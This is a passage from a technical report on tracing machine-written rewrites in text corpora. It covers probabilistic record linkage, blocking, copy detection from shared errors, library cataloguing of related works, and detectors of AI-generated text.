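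### Estimating m and u

Fellegi and Sunter suggested two ways of obtaining the probabilities. One uses known frequencies, such as how common each surname is, along with estimated error rates. The other uses only the files. With three clues, the seven unknowns are three values of m, three of u and the number of true matches. The files also provide seven rates: how often each clue agrees, how often each combination of two agrees, and how often all three do. These rates give seven equations that can be solved for the unknowns.

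Most current software uses expectation-maximisation instead. According to Binette and Steorts, Winkler (1988) and Jaro (1989) proposed it independently, and Jaro used it to compare a trial census of Tampa, Florida, with a follow-up survey. The procedure is:

1. Guess m and u for every clue, and the share of pairs that are true matches.
2. Use these guesses to calculate each pair's probability of being a match.
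3. Recalculate m, u and the share of matches from those probabilities. A pair with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a match and 0.2 of a non-match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure doesn't need pairs labeled in advance, which is a great advantage for detecting rewrites because few people have collections of rewrites with known sources. But it only separates pairs that agree on many clues from pairs that agree on few. The pairs that agree on many clues are mostly true matches when the records describe people, but with texts they might mostly be articles about the same event, whether or not one derives from the other.

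Measuring the probabilities directly is probably better for texts. A developer could ask several language models to rewrite a few thousand known works and count how often each clue still agrees, which gives m. Random pairs of texts from the corpus would give a first estimate of u, because almost none of them are true matches.

Even good estimates can't make up for clues that are too weak. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, simulated two files of 250 and 300 records with 200 people in common. Each record had four clues, with 2% errors, and one clue could change over time. When they linked every pair that agreed on all four clues, 41% of the links were false, because so many different people had the same combination of values. fastLink, which uses the Fellegi–Sunter model with expectation-maximisation, found 51% of the true links, and 30% of the links it made were false. The researchers'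 own program found 57% of the true links, and 18% of its links were false, on data that suited its assumptions. Names and uncommon figures should be far more distinctive than the clues in this simulation, but topic order might not be.

The match probabilities can also be used to estimate how many links are wrong. If 100 linked pairs each have a 95% probability of being a match, about five should be false. The estimate is only as good as the model, and anything that inflates the probabilities will make the links look more reliable than they are.

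### Blocking

As in near-duplicate matching, there are too many pairs to compare every one. The usual solution in record linkage is blocking, which means comparing only pairs that share some easily computed feature.

Newcombe and colleagues blocked on surnames. They converted each name to a Soundex code, the name's first letter plus three digits for the sounds that follow. Similar-sounding names usually get the same code. Ayad and Ayot, for example, both become A300. The computer compared a birth with a marriage only if the codes for the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name both agreed. Nearly 80% of the code pairs in the marriage file occurred only once, so a birth rarely had more than one or two candidates.

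Two records in different blocks are automatically treated as a non-link, even if every other clue agrees. In British Columbia, 1.6% of the true links had a spelling difference that changed a code. Newcombe and colleagues calculated that two further passes, each ignoring one of the two codes, would reduce this loss to about 0.16%.

Texts would need several passes too. One pass could compare only texts that share a rare name. If fewer than one document in 100,000 contains the name, a collection of ten million documents would have fewer than 100 candidates. Other passes could use uncommon numbers or distinctive words from the title. The passes would miss a rewrite only if it had lost every feature used for blocking.

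The bands used to find near-duplicates are also a form of blocking, and Binette and Steorts list locality-sensitive hashing among blocking methods. A developer could apply it to the set of names in each text instead of to the text's shingles. The bands would then group texts with the same people and places, even when the wording differs.

Another option is to search for candidates by meaning. For each record, Dasanaike's own program, EnsembleLink, retrieves the 30 closest records by embedding and the 30 closest by short runs of characters, and compares them more carefully. It did far better than fastLink and Splink on the paragraphs, and linked 1,000 records to a file of a million in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. But a pretraining corpus can have thousands of times as many documents, and the prior odds of a match fall as the collection grows.

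When shared names define a block, scoring those names again within the block counts the same evidence twice. In the worked example, one unrelated text in 1,000 shares the names of the suspected rewrite. In a collection of ten million, a block of texts sharing those names would contain about 10,000 documents, and the odds that a given one is the source would be about one in 11,000. Those odds already include the 9.8 bits of evidence from the names.

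### Clues that agree together

Adding the weights is valid only if the clues are conditionally independent. Among true matches, an error in one clue must not make an error in another more likely, and the same must hold for chance agreements among non-matches. In Fellegi and Sunter's example, two different people who happen to have the same name should be no more likely than any other two people to have the same address.

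Texts violate this assumption where it matters most. Two reporters who cover the Arden fire independently will both name Arden and its mill, and both will probably mention forty weavers. Both the names and the figures agree because the reporters are describing the same event.

In the worked example, suppose that 20% of the texts that share their names without any copying also share their uncommon figures. The chance that both clues agree without copying is then 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.0002, which is 400 times the value under the independence assumption. The odds after full agreement fall from about 1,900 to 1 to about 5 to 1. If 10% of those texts also share a title, instead of 0.2%, the odds fall by another factor of 50. The probability that one text derives from the other is then about 9%, even though all four clues agree.

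Fellegi and Sunter acknowledged that correlated clues would distort the probabilities, but they expected the links to remain fairly accurate if the records contained enough identifying information. A 2019 study by Xu and colleagues, as described by Binette and Steorts, partly supports them. A model that allowed for dependence between clues improved accuracy when the clues were weak but made little difference when they were strong. However, strong clues offer less protection against this problem with texts, because a shared topic can make all of them agree at once.

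*Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (Murray, 2016) describes log-linear models, which reduce the problem by adding terms for combinations of clues that tend to agree together. A simpler remedy is to treat names and figures as one clue. Estimating u from independent texts on the same subject, instead of from random pairs, would also help. Facts that every report of the fire contains would then have little weight, and most of the evidence would have to come from details that independent authors seldom share.

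### Shared errors

A shared mistake is stronger evidence that two texts are related than a shared correct fact. If a mill burned down on 3 March, the correct date in two texts could have come from separate sources. But if both texts give 13 March, one probably derives from the other, or both derive from the same faulty source.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a statistical model for finding the truth among websites that contradict one another. A majority vote fails if many sites have copied the same mistake. False stories spread this way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs that appeared in multiple sources.

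The model has three settings: the error rate of a source working independently (20% in one experiment by Dong and colleagues), the number of possible wrong answers (100), and the share of its material that a copier copies (80%). The table applies these values to a single fact, and its last column gives the results as match weights.

| The two sources give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copied | Weight for copying |
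|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | +0.3 bits |
| The same wrong answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | +8.6 bits |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | −2.3 bits |

One shared error is about as strong evidence of a common source as 33 shared correct answers. Independent sources rarely contain the same error because there are many possible errors but only one correct answer.

Using the model requires knowing which answers are wrong. The usual way to find out is to see what most sources say, but copying distorts the count. Dong and colleagues' program estimates which sources have copied, gives copied answers less weight in the vote, uses the new answers to estimate the copying again, and repeats the process. In an invented example with five sources, two had copied a third, errors included, and a simple majority was wrong about the employers of three of the five researchers. Allowing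 for copying corrected two of these errors, and also allowing for each source's accuracy corrected the third.

Dong and colleagues also tested the program on 24,364 listings that 877 online bookshops posted on AbeBooks, where shops often disagreed about a book's authors. Of the 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, it classed 508 as probably dependent. The researchers checked the author lists it chose against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote was right for 71% of the books, allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and the full model reached 89%. The improvement suggests that many of the 508 pairs really were dependent, but the researchers did not check directly whether any shop had copied another.

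Some errors are also easy to make without copying. The most common mistake in the majority's lists was a missing author, and two shops might each leave out the third author of a long list. One version of the model therefore allows some wrong answers to be more common than others.

For machine rewrites, shared errors have two further weaknesses. A language model might correct a well-known mistake while rewriting, which would remove the best clue. It might also add the same false detail whenever someone asks it about a subject. Two texts by the same model could then share an error even though neither derives from the other or from a common human source. Shared errors are probably most useful when they are obscure and occur in a text that predates language models.

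### Which text came first

A high match probability does not show which text is the original. The basic version of Dong and colleagues' model has the same limitation, because two sources share the same errors whichever one copied the other.

Dong and colleagues estimated the direction of copying by comparing the accuracy of the shared material with each source's overall accuracy. Suppose one history of Arden is right about 95% of its facts and another about 60%, and the facts they share are 95% right. The less accurate history probably copied from the more accurate one. This comparison doesn't help when two sources are about equally accurate. It was also weak in the example with five sources, where the program had clearly identified the three dependent sources by the final round but gave the two directions nearly equal probabilities for each pair, at most 0.55 against 0.44.

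Both texts may also derive from a third text. Dong and colleagues count two sources as dependent if they derive from a common source, and their model can give such a pair a high probability of dependence. If two newspapers run the same agency story and the agency's version is not in the corpus, a linkage program might wrongly identify one newspaper as the source of the other.

Reliable dates would settle many of these cases, but most web pages lack them. Even when both texts are dated, the earlier one could itself be a rewrite of something older.

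Linking texts also differs from linking people in a deeper way. If records A and B concern the same person, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well, but two texts linked to the same third text may be unrelated. A merger of a history of Arden and a history of Colne derives from both, but neither history derives from the other, so a program that grouped all linked texts together would wrongly treat all three as versions of one work. Many linkage programs also allow each record only one partner. That makes sense for a census and a follow-up survey, but Stern's book had at least ten imitations. To trace rewrites, a developer would have to drop that restriction and keep each link separate.

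### Redundant papers from one health survey

Matching by content can find related texts without these statistical methods if the field is narrow enough. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, looked for repeated studies based on NHANES, a US government health survey with public data. They called papers redundant if they examined the same exposure (a possible cause, such as diet) and the same outcome (a possible effect, such as kidney disease) in the same national population.

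The researchers started with 15,597 publications from January 2021 to July 2025. They compiled a list of 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, merged synonyms such as "depressive symptoms" and "depression", and searched the titles for terms on the list. This left 3,465 papers. They read the titles and abstracts of these, ignoring small differences in details such as survey years or age range, and found 411 redundant papers on 156 combinations of exposure and outcome. One combination, a dietary and lifestyle score with chronic kidney disease, was the subject of six papers within a year.

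In linkage terms, this was exact agreement on a few fields followed by clerical review, without weights or probabilities. The fields were distinctive enough to make these unnecessary, because papers of this type nearly always name their exposure and outcome in the title. Few other kinds of writing are so regular. The researchers note that their search would have missed better-concealed duplicates, and they did not measure its recall.

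They then tested whether a plagiarism checker would recognise machine rewrites of such papers. They had three language models write one manuscript each from published papers and told the models to change the syntax to avoid detection. They also changed the survey years and adjusted the numbers to fit, which would weaken any method that relied on numbers alone. Each manuscript took about two hours, including manual corrections.

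iThenticate, a checker that publishers use, gave the three manuscripts overall similarity scores of 26%, 19% and 14%. No single source accounted for more than 5% of any manuscript, and according to guidance from the publisher Springer Nature, individual scores of 1% to 5% are generally no sign of plagiarism. Yet each manuscript still had the same exposure, outcome and population as the papers behind it, so a search on those fields should have found the connection. Three manuscripts are too few to estimate how often a checker would miss such a rewrite, but they show that it can happen without much effort.

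By contrast, nobody knows how the 411 published papers were written. Their redundancy does not prove that AI was involved, or even that one paper derives from another, because they all use the same survey and separate teams can study the same question. The list of exposures and outcomes allows 35,154 combinations. If each of 3,465 papers used a combination chosen at random, about 170 pairs of papers would match by chance, and real authors favour popular topics, which makes matches more likely. Many of the 3,465 papers studied narrower groups of patients and so did not count as redundant, but some of the 411 could easily have duplicated other papers by accident.

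Chance is a weaker explanation for the growth in redundant papers, which rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024 while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. Maupin and colleagues see no plausible explanation for the surge other than paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts and sell the authorship. Many of the redundant papers reached journals at nearly the same time, before any of the others had been published. This timing suggests a shared template more than copying from a published paper, although a fashion for a new health measure could have a similar effect.

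The timing, after ChatGPT's release, makes it plausible that language models contributed. But Maupin and colleagues say that their findings do not reveal the mechanism, and that one cannot tell from manuscripts alone whether they came from a paper mill or from researchers using AI in a field they do not know well. In an earlier study of the same survey, *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues also did not attribute individual papers to paper mills.

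## The case for library cataloguing

A high match weight is evidence that two texts are related, but it doesn't show how. Suppose Stern's book gets a second edition, a German translation, a review and an AI summary. All four would share names and figures with the original, and most would share part of its title. A developer might want to delete the older edition, keep the review and trace the summary back to Stern, but a single score does little to distinguish these cases.

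Library cataloguers have dealt with related texts since the nineteenth century. They name the relation, such as "translation of", and record it in the catalogue. Anyone who finds one text can then find the other and see how they are related.

Cataloguers also deny that similar content is enough to establish a relation. The Library Reference Model (IFLA, 2024), a framework for cataloguing rules published by the international federation of library associations, gives the example of two introductory calculus textbooks. If their authors worked independently, the books are separate works, however much they have in common. An embedding would place such books close together, and a program that compared the order of topics might link them too, because most calculus courses cover topics in a similar order.

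### One novel at four levels

The model separates four things that people call a book. In one of IFLA's examples, Agatha Christie's novel *They Do It with Mirrors*, the *work* is Christie's creation, whatever words convey it. An *expression* is a particular set of words, such as the English text Christie wrote. A *manifestation* is a publication of those words, such as William Collins's 1952 UK edition. An *item* is one copy of that edition.

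The table adds some other versions. The last three rows are generic or invented.

| Text | Work | Expression | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *They Do It with Mirrors*, Collins, 1952 | Christie's novel | Christie's English text | UK edition |
| *Murder with Mirrors*, Dodd, Mead, 1952 | Same | Same | US edition |
| A French translation | Same | New | New |
| An abridgement that only cuts passages | Same | New | New |
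| An AI summary sold as *The Mirror Trick* by "Clara Vane" | New | New | New |

A search for shared wording would match the first two rows despite their different titles, and might find the abridgement if it measured containment. It would miss the translation, which the catalogue files under the same work as the others.

The summary is a new work, because IFLA counts abstracts, digests and summaries as new. The catalogue can still connect it to the novel through the model's *transformation* relation. This links a new work to the earlier work that someone changed to make it, for instance by paraphrasing it or adapting it for children. IFLA's examples include Mary Lamb's retelling of Shakespeare's *Cymbeline* and the novel *Pride and Prejudice and Zombies*. A weaker relation, *inspiration*, covers cases such as *West Side Story* and *Romeo and Juliet*, where the earlier work supplied only ideas.

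A third relation, *derivation*, connects two expressions of the same work and can record a chain. For example, the French translation of one of Yukio Mishima's novels derives from the English translation, not directly from the Japanese. A linkage program might find that all three texts are related, but it would have trouble working out the order. A catalogue entry can record the order if somebody knows it, though IFLA acknowledges that the exact source of a translation or revision is often unknown.

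### Types of relationship

The best-known list of relations between texts comes from the librarian Barbara Tillett, who studied cataloguing rules from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. *Relationships in Organizing Systems* lists her seven types, and the table shows how they apply to an invented history of Arden.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | A reprint of the history |
| Derivative | A translation or summary of it |
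| Descriptive | A review of it |
| Whole–part | An anthology that includes it |
| Accompanying | A teacher's guide for use with it |
| Sequential | A second volume that continues it |
| Shared characteristic | An independent history of the same town |

The last type in Tillett's scheme covers texts that are easily mistaken for copies when they are linked by content. The scheme treats a shared subject as a separate relation, so a cataloguer can record that two histories are about the same town without implying that anyone copied.

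Richard Smiraglia, who studies how catalogues organise knowledge, divided the derivative type into seven categories: simultaneous editions, such as a British and an American one; successive editions, such as a revised second edition; translations; amplifications, which add material such as a commentary; extractions, such as abridgements and excerpts; adaptations, such as simplified versions and screenplays; and performances.

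In 1999 Smiraglia and Gregory Leazer estimated that about 30% of the works in WorldCat, the combined catalogue of thousands of libraries, had derivatives. Those works belonged to families averaging 3.54 members, according to *Relationships in Organizing Systems*, and famous works such as Shakespeare's plays had much larger families. If the average includes the original, 100 original works would have about 76 derivatives in total.

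These figures describe what libraries held before language models existed, so they are useful as a baseline but not as an estimate of how many machine rewrites there are now. Stern's book and the ten imitations she found formed a family of eleven within days of publication. A new technology book would once have had to be very successful to have a family that large.

### Where machine rewrites belong

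Most kinds of machine rewrite fit obviously into Tillett's and Smiraglia's schemes, but it is sometimes harder to tell which level of the Library Reference Model they belong to.

| Machine rewrite | Tillett's type | Smiraglia's category | Level in IFLA's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim copy | Equivalence | None needed | Same expression, new manifestation |
| Paraphrase | Derivative | Adaptation | Usually a new work |
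| Summary | Derivative | Extraction | New work |
| Expansion | Derivative | Amplification | Depends on what the model added |
| Merger | Derivative of each source | Extraction or adaptation | New work |
| Translation | Derivative | Translation | New expression |

It is unclear how to catalogue a machine expansion of a human work. IFLA treats separable additions, such as notes and illustrations, as works of their own that accompany the original text. This rule would cover a machine commentary printed after each chapter, but not padding mixed into every sentence, which can't be separated from the original.

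The model also has a gap in how it treats mergers. Its formal definition allows a work to be a transformation of only one earlier work, although one of IFLA's own examples is a scientific journal formed by merging three others. Under the formal definition, a catalogue would have to choose one source for a merged history of Arden and Colne. Tracing requires it to list both, which it could do by following the example instead.

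Paraphrases are the hardest case. Under IFLA's rules, a revised or modified text is a new expression of the same work, but paraphrases and rewritings usually count as new works. The distinction is supposed to depend on whether the new version involved "a significant degree of independent intellectual or artistic effort". That test is reasonable for Mary Lamb, but its meaning is much less clear when a program rewords a chapter in a few seconds. A cataloguer could argue that the program contributed no intellectual effort, so even a thorough paraphrase is just another expression of the same work, or could ignore how the text was produced and call it a new work because so much of its form is new.

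IFLA's second test is whether most users, for most general purposes, would regard the two texts as intellectually equivalent. The answer depends on who the users are. A reader who wants to know what happened to the Arden mill would be satisfied with the paraphrase, but a historian who needs the exact date would not. A developer who wants to avoid training on the same content twice might consider the two sentences equivalent, while the original's author might insist that they are not.

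A catalogue can record a rewrite's source whether it treats the rewrite as a new work or as a version of the original, so the choice is less important for tracing. It matters more to a developer who groups texts by work and keeps one from each group. That would remove translations and revised editions but keep summaries and most paraphrases, which count as new works. To find those rewrites, the developer would also have to follow the recorded relations between works.

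### Grouping editions by author and title

Cataloguers cannot compare every pair of books by hand, so large catalogues group versions of a work automatically. OCLC, which runs WorldCat, developed a "work-set algorithm". OCLC's *Work Records in WorldCat* describes how the program standardises the author's name and the title in each record and joins them into a key. Records with the same key go into the same group. For example, "Christie, Agatha" and "CHRISTIE, AGATHA." would produce the same key for the same title.

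The program also uses authority records, in which libraries list the different names and titles used for the same person or work. Comparing titles alone would separate *They Do It with Mirrors* from *Murder with Mirrors*, but the program can match them if an authority record lists both. Hickey, O'Neill and Toves (2002), in *Experiments with the IFLA Functional Requirements for Bibliographic Records (FRBR)*, tried the approach on all of WorldCat, using a predecessor of the Library Reference Model. They reported "reasonable success" in finding all the manifestations of a work.

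The method is fast because it sorts keys instead of comparing pairs, as with the hash codes that find exact copies. But it uses the author and title in the record without checking them. The imitation of Stern's book credited to "Sophie Mercer" would get its own key. That is right in one sense, because a summary is a new work, but nothing in the key would connect it to Stern. The near-verbatim copy of Kendzior's book would also get its own key, because its listed author is invented, and that would be wrong.

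### Comparing whole books

A project at the University of Denver compared the texts of volumes in the HathiTrust Digital Library, which holds more than 17 million scanned books from many libraries and therefore many versions of the same works. The catalogue records alone were not enough to identify these versions. Just over 2% of the volumes had a formatted list of contents, so the records seldom showed that an anthology included a novel that the collection also held separately.

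Organisciak and Ryan (2020), in *Improving Text Relationship Modeling with Artificial Data*, trained a program to assign each pair of books to one of five classes: the same work, different volumes of one work, the first book containing the second, the first book forming part of the second, or different works. The program worked as follows:

1. It split each book into chunks of 5,000 words.
2. It turned every word into a list of 300 numbers and added up the lists in each chunk, which gave one embedding per chunk.
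3. It calculated the cosine similarity between every chunk of one book and every chunk of the other, and arranged the results in a grid.
4. A neural network of the type used to recognise images looked for patterns in the grid. A second part of the network compared embeddings of the two books as wholes, to take account of their subjects.

If two books have the same text, the grid has a dark diagonal line from corner to corner, because each chunk matches the chunk at the same position in the other book. If one book is part of the other, the line crosses the full width of the grid but only part of its height, or the reverse. The shape of the line therefore shows how the books are related, which a single similarity score could not do.

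The main difficulty was a shortage of training examples. Organisciak and Ryan could extract only 11,903 whole–part pairs from the catalogue data, or 0.63% of all their training pairs. They made another 272,475 by cutting real books into pieces and joining short books into false anthologies. Adding these raised the share of books inside other books that the program found from 29% to 76%, but the share of its reports that were right fell from 96% to 82%. The results for books that contained another were almost the same.

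The true precision may have been somewhat higher, because the catalogue data used to mark the answers contained errors. The researchers also trained a program to recognise books that overlap without either containing the other. They checked ten pairs that it had confidently classed this way, and most involved mistakes in the catalogue data or the printing. In one pair, the catalogue described a scan as volume 9 of a list of British animals, but the scan also contained a separate catalogue of birds.

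In *Reducing Redundancy Bias in Digital Library Collections*, VandenBosch, Organisciak and Matusiak describe how the project extended this to 8.7 million English-language works. Comparing every pair would have taken about 38 trillion comparisons, so the project used a quick search to find the nearest neighbours among some 108 million chunks and passed only those candidates to the neural network. The resulting public dataset gives the relation between books and suggests the most representative copy of each work.

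This is the cataloguing method closest to what tracing needs, and parts of it might work on machine rewrites. Word embeddings place synonyms near each other, and adding them up ignores word order, so a chapter and its paraphrase could produce similar chunks. If the rewrite kept the chapter order, the diagonal line might still appear. The project did not test this, however. Organisciak and Ryan mention abridgements as one kind of whole–part relation, but their examples came from multi-volume sets, in which the shared passages are identical apart from scanning errors.

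Text length also limits the method. An 80,000-word book has 16 chunks, but a 10,000-word summary has only two, which is too few to form much of a line. Most web articles are shorter than a single chunk. Applying the method to web pages would require much smaller chunks, which would leave far more chunks to compare.

Catalogue data also reaches some pretraining corpora directly. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a 242-billion-token dataset made from Harvard Library's collections. Its developers used hashing to find volumes with nearly identical text, and counted these as duplicates even if they were different editions. They described the process as non-destructive, because users might differ in how they want to treat duplicates. This is closer to a librarian's approach than to the usual practice of deleting all but one copy.

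### Recording the use of AI

Cataloguers have had to decide how to describe machine-written books. The Program for Cooperative Cataloging, a network of libraries that share records, issued guidance in November 2023, according to UWM's *Ethical AI and Librarianship* (2025). Its topics include whether an AI program can be an author and how to credit the people who operate it.

*Robots in the Catalog* (Oliver and Echols, 2026) summarises the guidance on cataloguing AI-generated works as of January 2026. Cataloguers list the AI program as a "related work" rather than an author, credit the people who used it or edited its output, and add a note and a genre term such as "Computer-generated literature". This guidance applied to the original version of RDA, the cataloguing rules that many English-speaking libraries use. Libraries in the Program for Cooperative Cataloging are moving to a newer version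 between 2024 and 2027, and the program updated its guidance in May 2026.

"Related work" means something different in cataloguing than in tracing. If a cataloguer knew that ChatGPT had written *The Mirror Trick*, the record would name ChatGPT as a related work because the program produced the text. The cataloguer would have to add a second relation to identify Christie's novel as the source.

Libraries apply the guidance in different ways. Oliver and Echols compared three universities, whose practices included putting a warning in the summary that readers see first and returning AI-generated books to the vendor uncatalogued. SHARE's *Member Comment Requested for the Proposed AI/ Computer-Generated Material Policy* proposed that member libraries in Illinois should label books that appear to be AI-generated, as well as those with a statement that they are. This would catch more AI-generated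 books, but libraries would also label some human-written books by mistake.

Publishers have their own codes in ONIX, a format maintained by the standards organisation EDItEUR for sending information about new books to shops and libraries. According to BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 62 released*, EDItEUR added a code to the list for unnamed contributors in 2023, and publishers can use it when an AI program created some of a book's content, such as text or images. BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 74 released* describes two newer codes that link to evidence that a book contains no AI-generated content. One is for a certificate from an outside scheme, and the other is for the publisher's own declaration.

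The link must lead to a page about that specific book, which makes false claims a little easier to check. But standards differ between certification schemes. Some allow limited use of AI for research or spell-checking, and some ignore illustrations. EDItEUR describes the codes as exploratory, and none of them identifies the human book that a machine rewrite came from.

### False authors and too few cataloguers

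These labels all depend on someone telling the truth, and the people who sell machine rewrites have good reasons not to. Apple's customers would presumably have been less willing to pay $9.99 for "Sophie Mercer's" book if the listing had said it was a machine summary of Stern's. Oliver and Echols point out that many AI-generated books claim to have human authors. One of these books has a section about a photographer who never existed, with several AI-generated "self-portraits", followed by a shorter section about the real author.

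Catalogues that take in books automatically have little defence against this. 404 Media, a technology news site, searched Google Books for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase that ChatGPT often used in its answers. The search returned dozens of books. Some were about AI and quoted the phrase deliberately, but most of those in the first eight pages of results appeared to be AI-generated books on other subjects, and Google Books had not labelled them. A guide to Twitter published in March 2024 included a statement that its information dated from September 2021. The search could find only books whose sellers had not deleted the phrase, so there were probably many more.

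A careful cataloguer can check, as Oliver and Echols suggest, whether an author has a web presence, publishes several books a year on unrelated subjects, or has reviews from other people. These checks might expose "Sophie Mercer", but they would not reveal the source of her book. They also take time, which libraries are short of. Hanging Together, OCLC's research blog, reports that even experienced staff cannot keep up with the material waiting to be described. That material includes self-published books and items without an ISBN, the standard number that identifies a published book. Machine rewrites are likely to be concentrated in those categories.

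Cataloguing web pages by hand is impractical. At one minute per page, an average Common Crawl scan would take one cataloguer about 26,000 years of full-time work. AI could do some of this work. Hanging Together discusses using it to draft brief records and to choose the best of several existing ones. But a program that drafts a record from a false title page will copy the false author unless it also compares the text with other texts, in which case it faces the same problem as the other methods.

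### Trusted dates and lists of sources

Library catalogues could help trace rewrites even if nobody catalogues the rewrites themselves. Libraries have already catalogued a large share of the books that someone might rewrite, and those records are mostly reliable because they describe ordinary published books. A tracing program could use them as a list of possible sources to compare with suspicious texts.

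A shorter list makes linkage much easier. In the worked example from the previous section, a text that agreed with a candidate only on names and uncommon figures had a 1.6% chance of deriving from it, because the source could have been any of ten million texts. If the source were certain to be among 100,000 catalogued books, the same evidence would raise that chance to about 62%. The improvement depends on choosing the list by something unrelated to the clues, such as language and date of publication. If all 100,000 books were about English mill towns, more of them would share names by chance, and the gain would be smaller.

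Library records can also supply dates that web pages lack. Many countries have legal deposit, which requires publishers to give copies of their books to a national library. One of IFLA's examples is a French ebook, *Pop Culture* by Richard Memeteau, which the National Library of France received on 1 February 2016 and whose deposit number contains that date. If a text with the same content appeared on a website in 2025, the deposit would be good evidence that the book came first. The book also predates ChatGPT by more than six years, so it is almost certainly not a machine rewrite itself.

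Deposit dates can still mislead when an imitation comes out before the original, as with the colouring book of literary cats. A library that received both books on publication would have recorded the imitation as the earlier work. The advance record from the original's publisher could correct the mistake, because publishers usually announce books months ahead.

Authority files can give each author a permanent identifier, such as an ISNI, an international standard number for people and organisations known to the public. Agatha Christie has one, and Mary Westmacott, the name she used for her romantic novels, has another. An identifier with decades of publications behind it is hard to fake. A missing identifier is only weak evidence against "Sophie Mercer", because many genuine first-time authors also lack one.

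Programs can already connect untidy book data to these files. *BookReconciler*, an open-source tool, uses little more than a title and an author to find matching identifiers at the Library of Congress, OCLC and elsewhere, and a person checks the results. Its accuracy was nearly perfect for prize-winning American books but lower for contemporary fiction from around the world, because library records for non-English books are less complete. A source list built this way would protect some authors better than others.

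A collection built from library catalogues would consist mostly of books. Libraries do not catalogue individual news stories, blog posts or recipes in the same way, and these are probably the sources of most machine rewrites on the web. Publishers' archives could supply some of the missing records for news, since agencies and newspapers know when they released each story. For the rest of the web, the earliest dated crawl that contains a page may be the closest equivalent to a deposit record.

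## The case for testing whether a machine wrote the text

Matching, linkage and cataloguing all fail when nobody has collected or catalogued the source. A developer who only wants to keep machine rewrites out of a pretraining corpus might not need the source, because they could detect machine-written text and filter it out, regardless of whose work it came from.

An AI-text detector examines one document at a time, so doubling the corpus doubles the work, whereas a method that compares every pair of documents would have roughly four times as many pairs to check. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram at about 30 texts per second. At that speed, one machine would take about 20 months to test the 1.6 billion pages with enough text in an average Common Crawl scan, and 600 machines would take about a day.

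### How a detector scores a text

*SnapJudge* (2026) divides detectors into two families. The first uses a language model's predictions. Machine text tends to be easier for a language model to predict than human text, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text. Text on some subjects is hard to predict whoever writes it. The detector Binoculars allows for this by dividing a text's perplexity by a second figure, calculated from two models together.

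The second family learns from labelled examples, and Open Pangram belongs to it. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, describe the training:

1. They collected human reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages from before the release of large language models in 2022.
2. They had language models write a counterpart to each text, and also edit the human texts using 303 different instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes".
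3. They measured how far each edited text had moved from its original. One measure was the distance between the two embeddings. The other was the share of phrases in the edited text that had no close match in meaning in the original.
4. They trained a language model to predict this distance from the edited text alone.

Training therefore requires the source of every edited text, but the finished detector estimates how much a machine has changed a text without using or identifying its source. The phrase measure also counts deleting passages as no change, so a detector trained on it would learn to treat an abridgement that only makes cuts as human writing.

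*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses the detector Open Pangram, which scores text from 0 to 1, and treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and those in between as AI-edited. Pangram, which makes the detector, tested the larger of its two free models on about 4,000 fully human and fully machine-written texts, and the model separated them almost perfectly. When the company added 2,031 edited texts and had the model choose among all three labels, accuracy fell to 89.5%.

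Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to give 1% false alarms on test collections, but among web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so page templates probably caused many of them. Open Pangram also found only 36% of machine-written texts in languages other than English. Pangram 4, the paid detector from the same company, found 71% of those texts and flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. The false alarms therefore seem to be a weakness of the free Open Pangram model more than of detection in general.

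General-purpose models can now also detect machine-written text when prompted to. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested ten of them on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1. At the lower price, scoring every eligible page in one Common Crawl scan would cost about $43 million if the pages were as long as the test documents. A developer would more likely run a small detector on every page and send only the doubtful ones to a general-purpose model.

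Imitations of a particular writer are harder to detect. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Pangram missed 10.1% of passages in which a model copied an author's style, and a rival detector, GPTZero, missed 10.8%.

### Scoring a whole corpus

A developer may only want to know whether a batch of text contains a lot of machine prose. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a test for this that calculates three statistics:

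- **Lexical diversity** is the variety of words in a text. Machine text tends to draw on a narrower vocabulary.
- **Tail truncation** is a shortage of rare phrases. The program measures how steeply phrase frequencies fall from the commonest phrase to the rarest.
- **Disagreement between models** is how much three small language models differ on how predictable a document is. They tend to differ less on machine text.

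SynthSentry averages each statistic over the batch, leaving out the most extreme documents, and compares the results with human text from before generative AI. The score is a Mahalanobis distance:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the batch's three statistics, μ contains their averages in human text, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each statistic varies and how much they vary together. If the statistics varied independently, a batch that was 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the human averages would score √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. When two statistics usually move together, including Σ avoids counting the same evidence twice, a problem that correlated clues also cause in record linkage.

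To set a threshold, the program scores many random batches of human text and finds the score that, say, 5% of them exceed. The developer then removes the highest-scoring parts of the corpus until the rest scores below the threshold.

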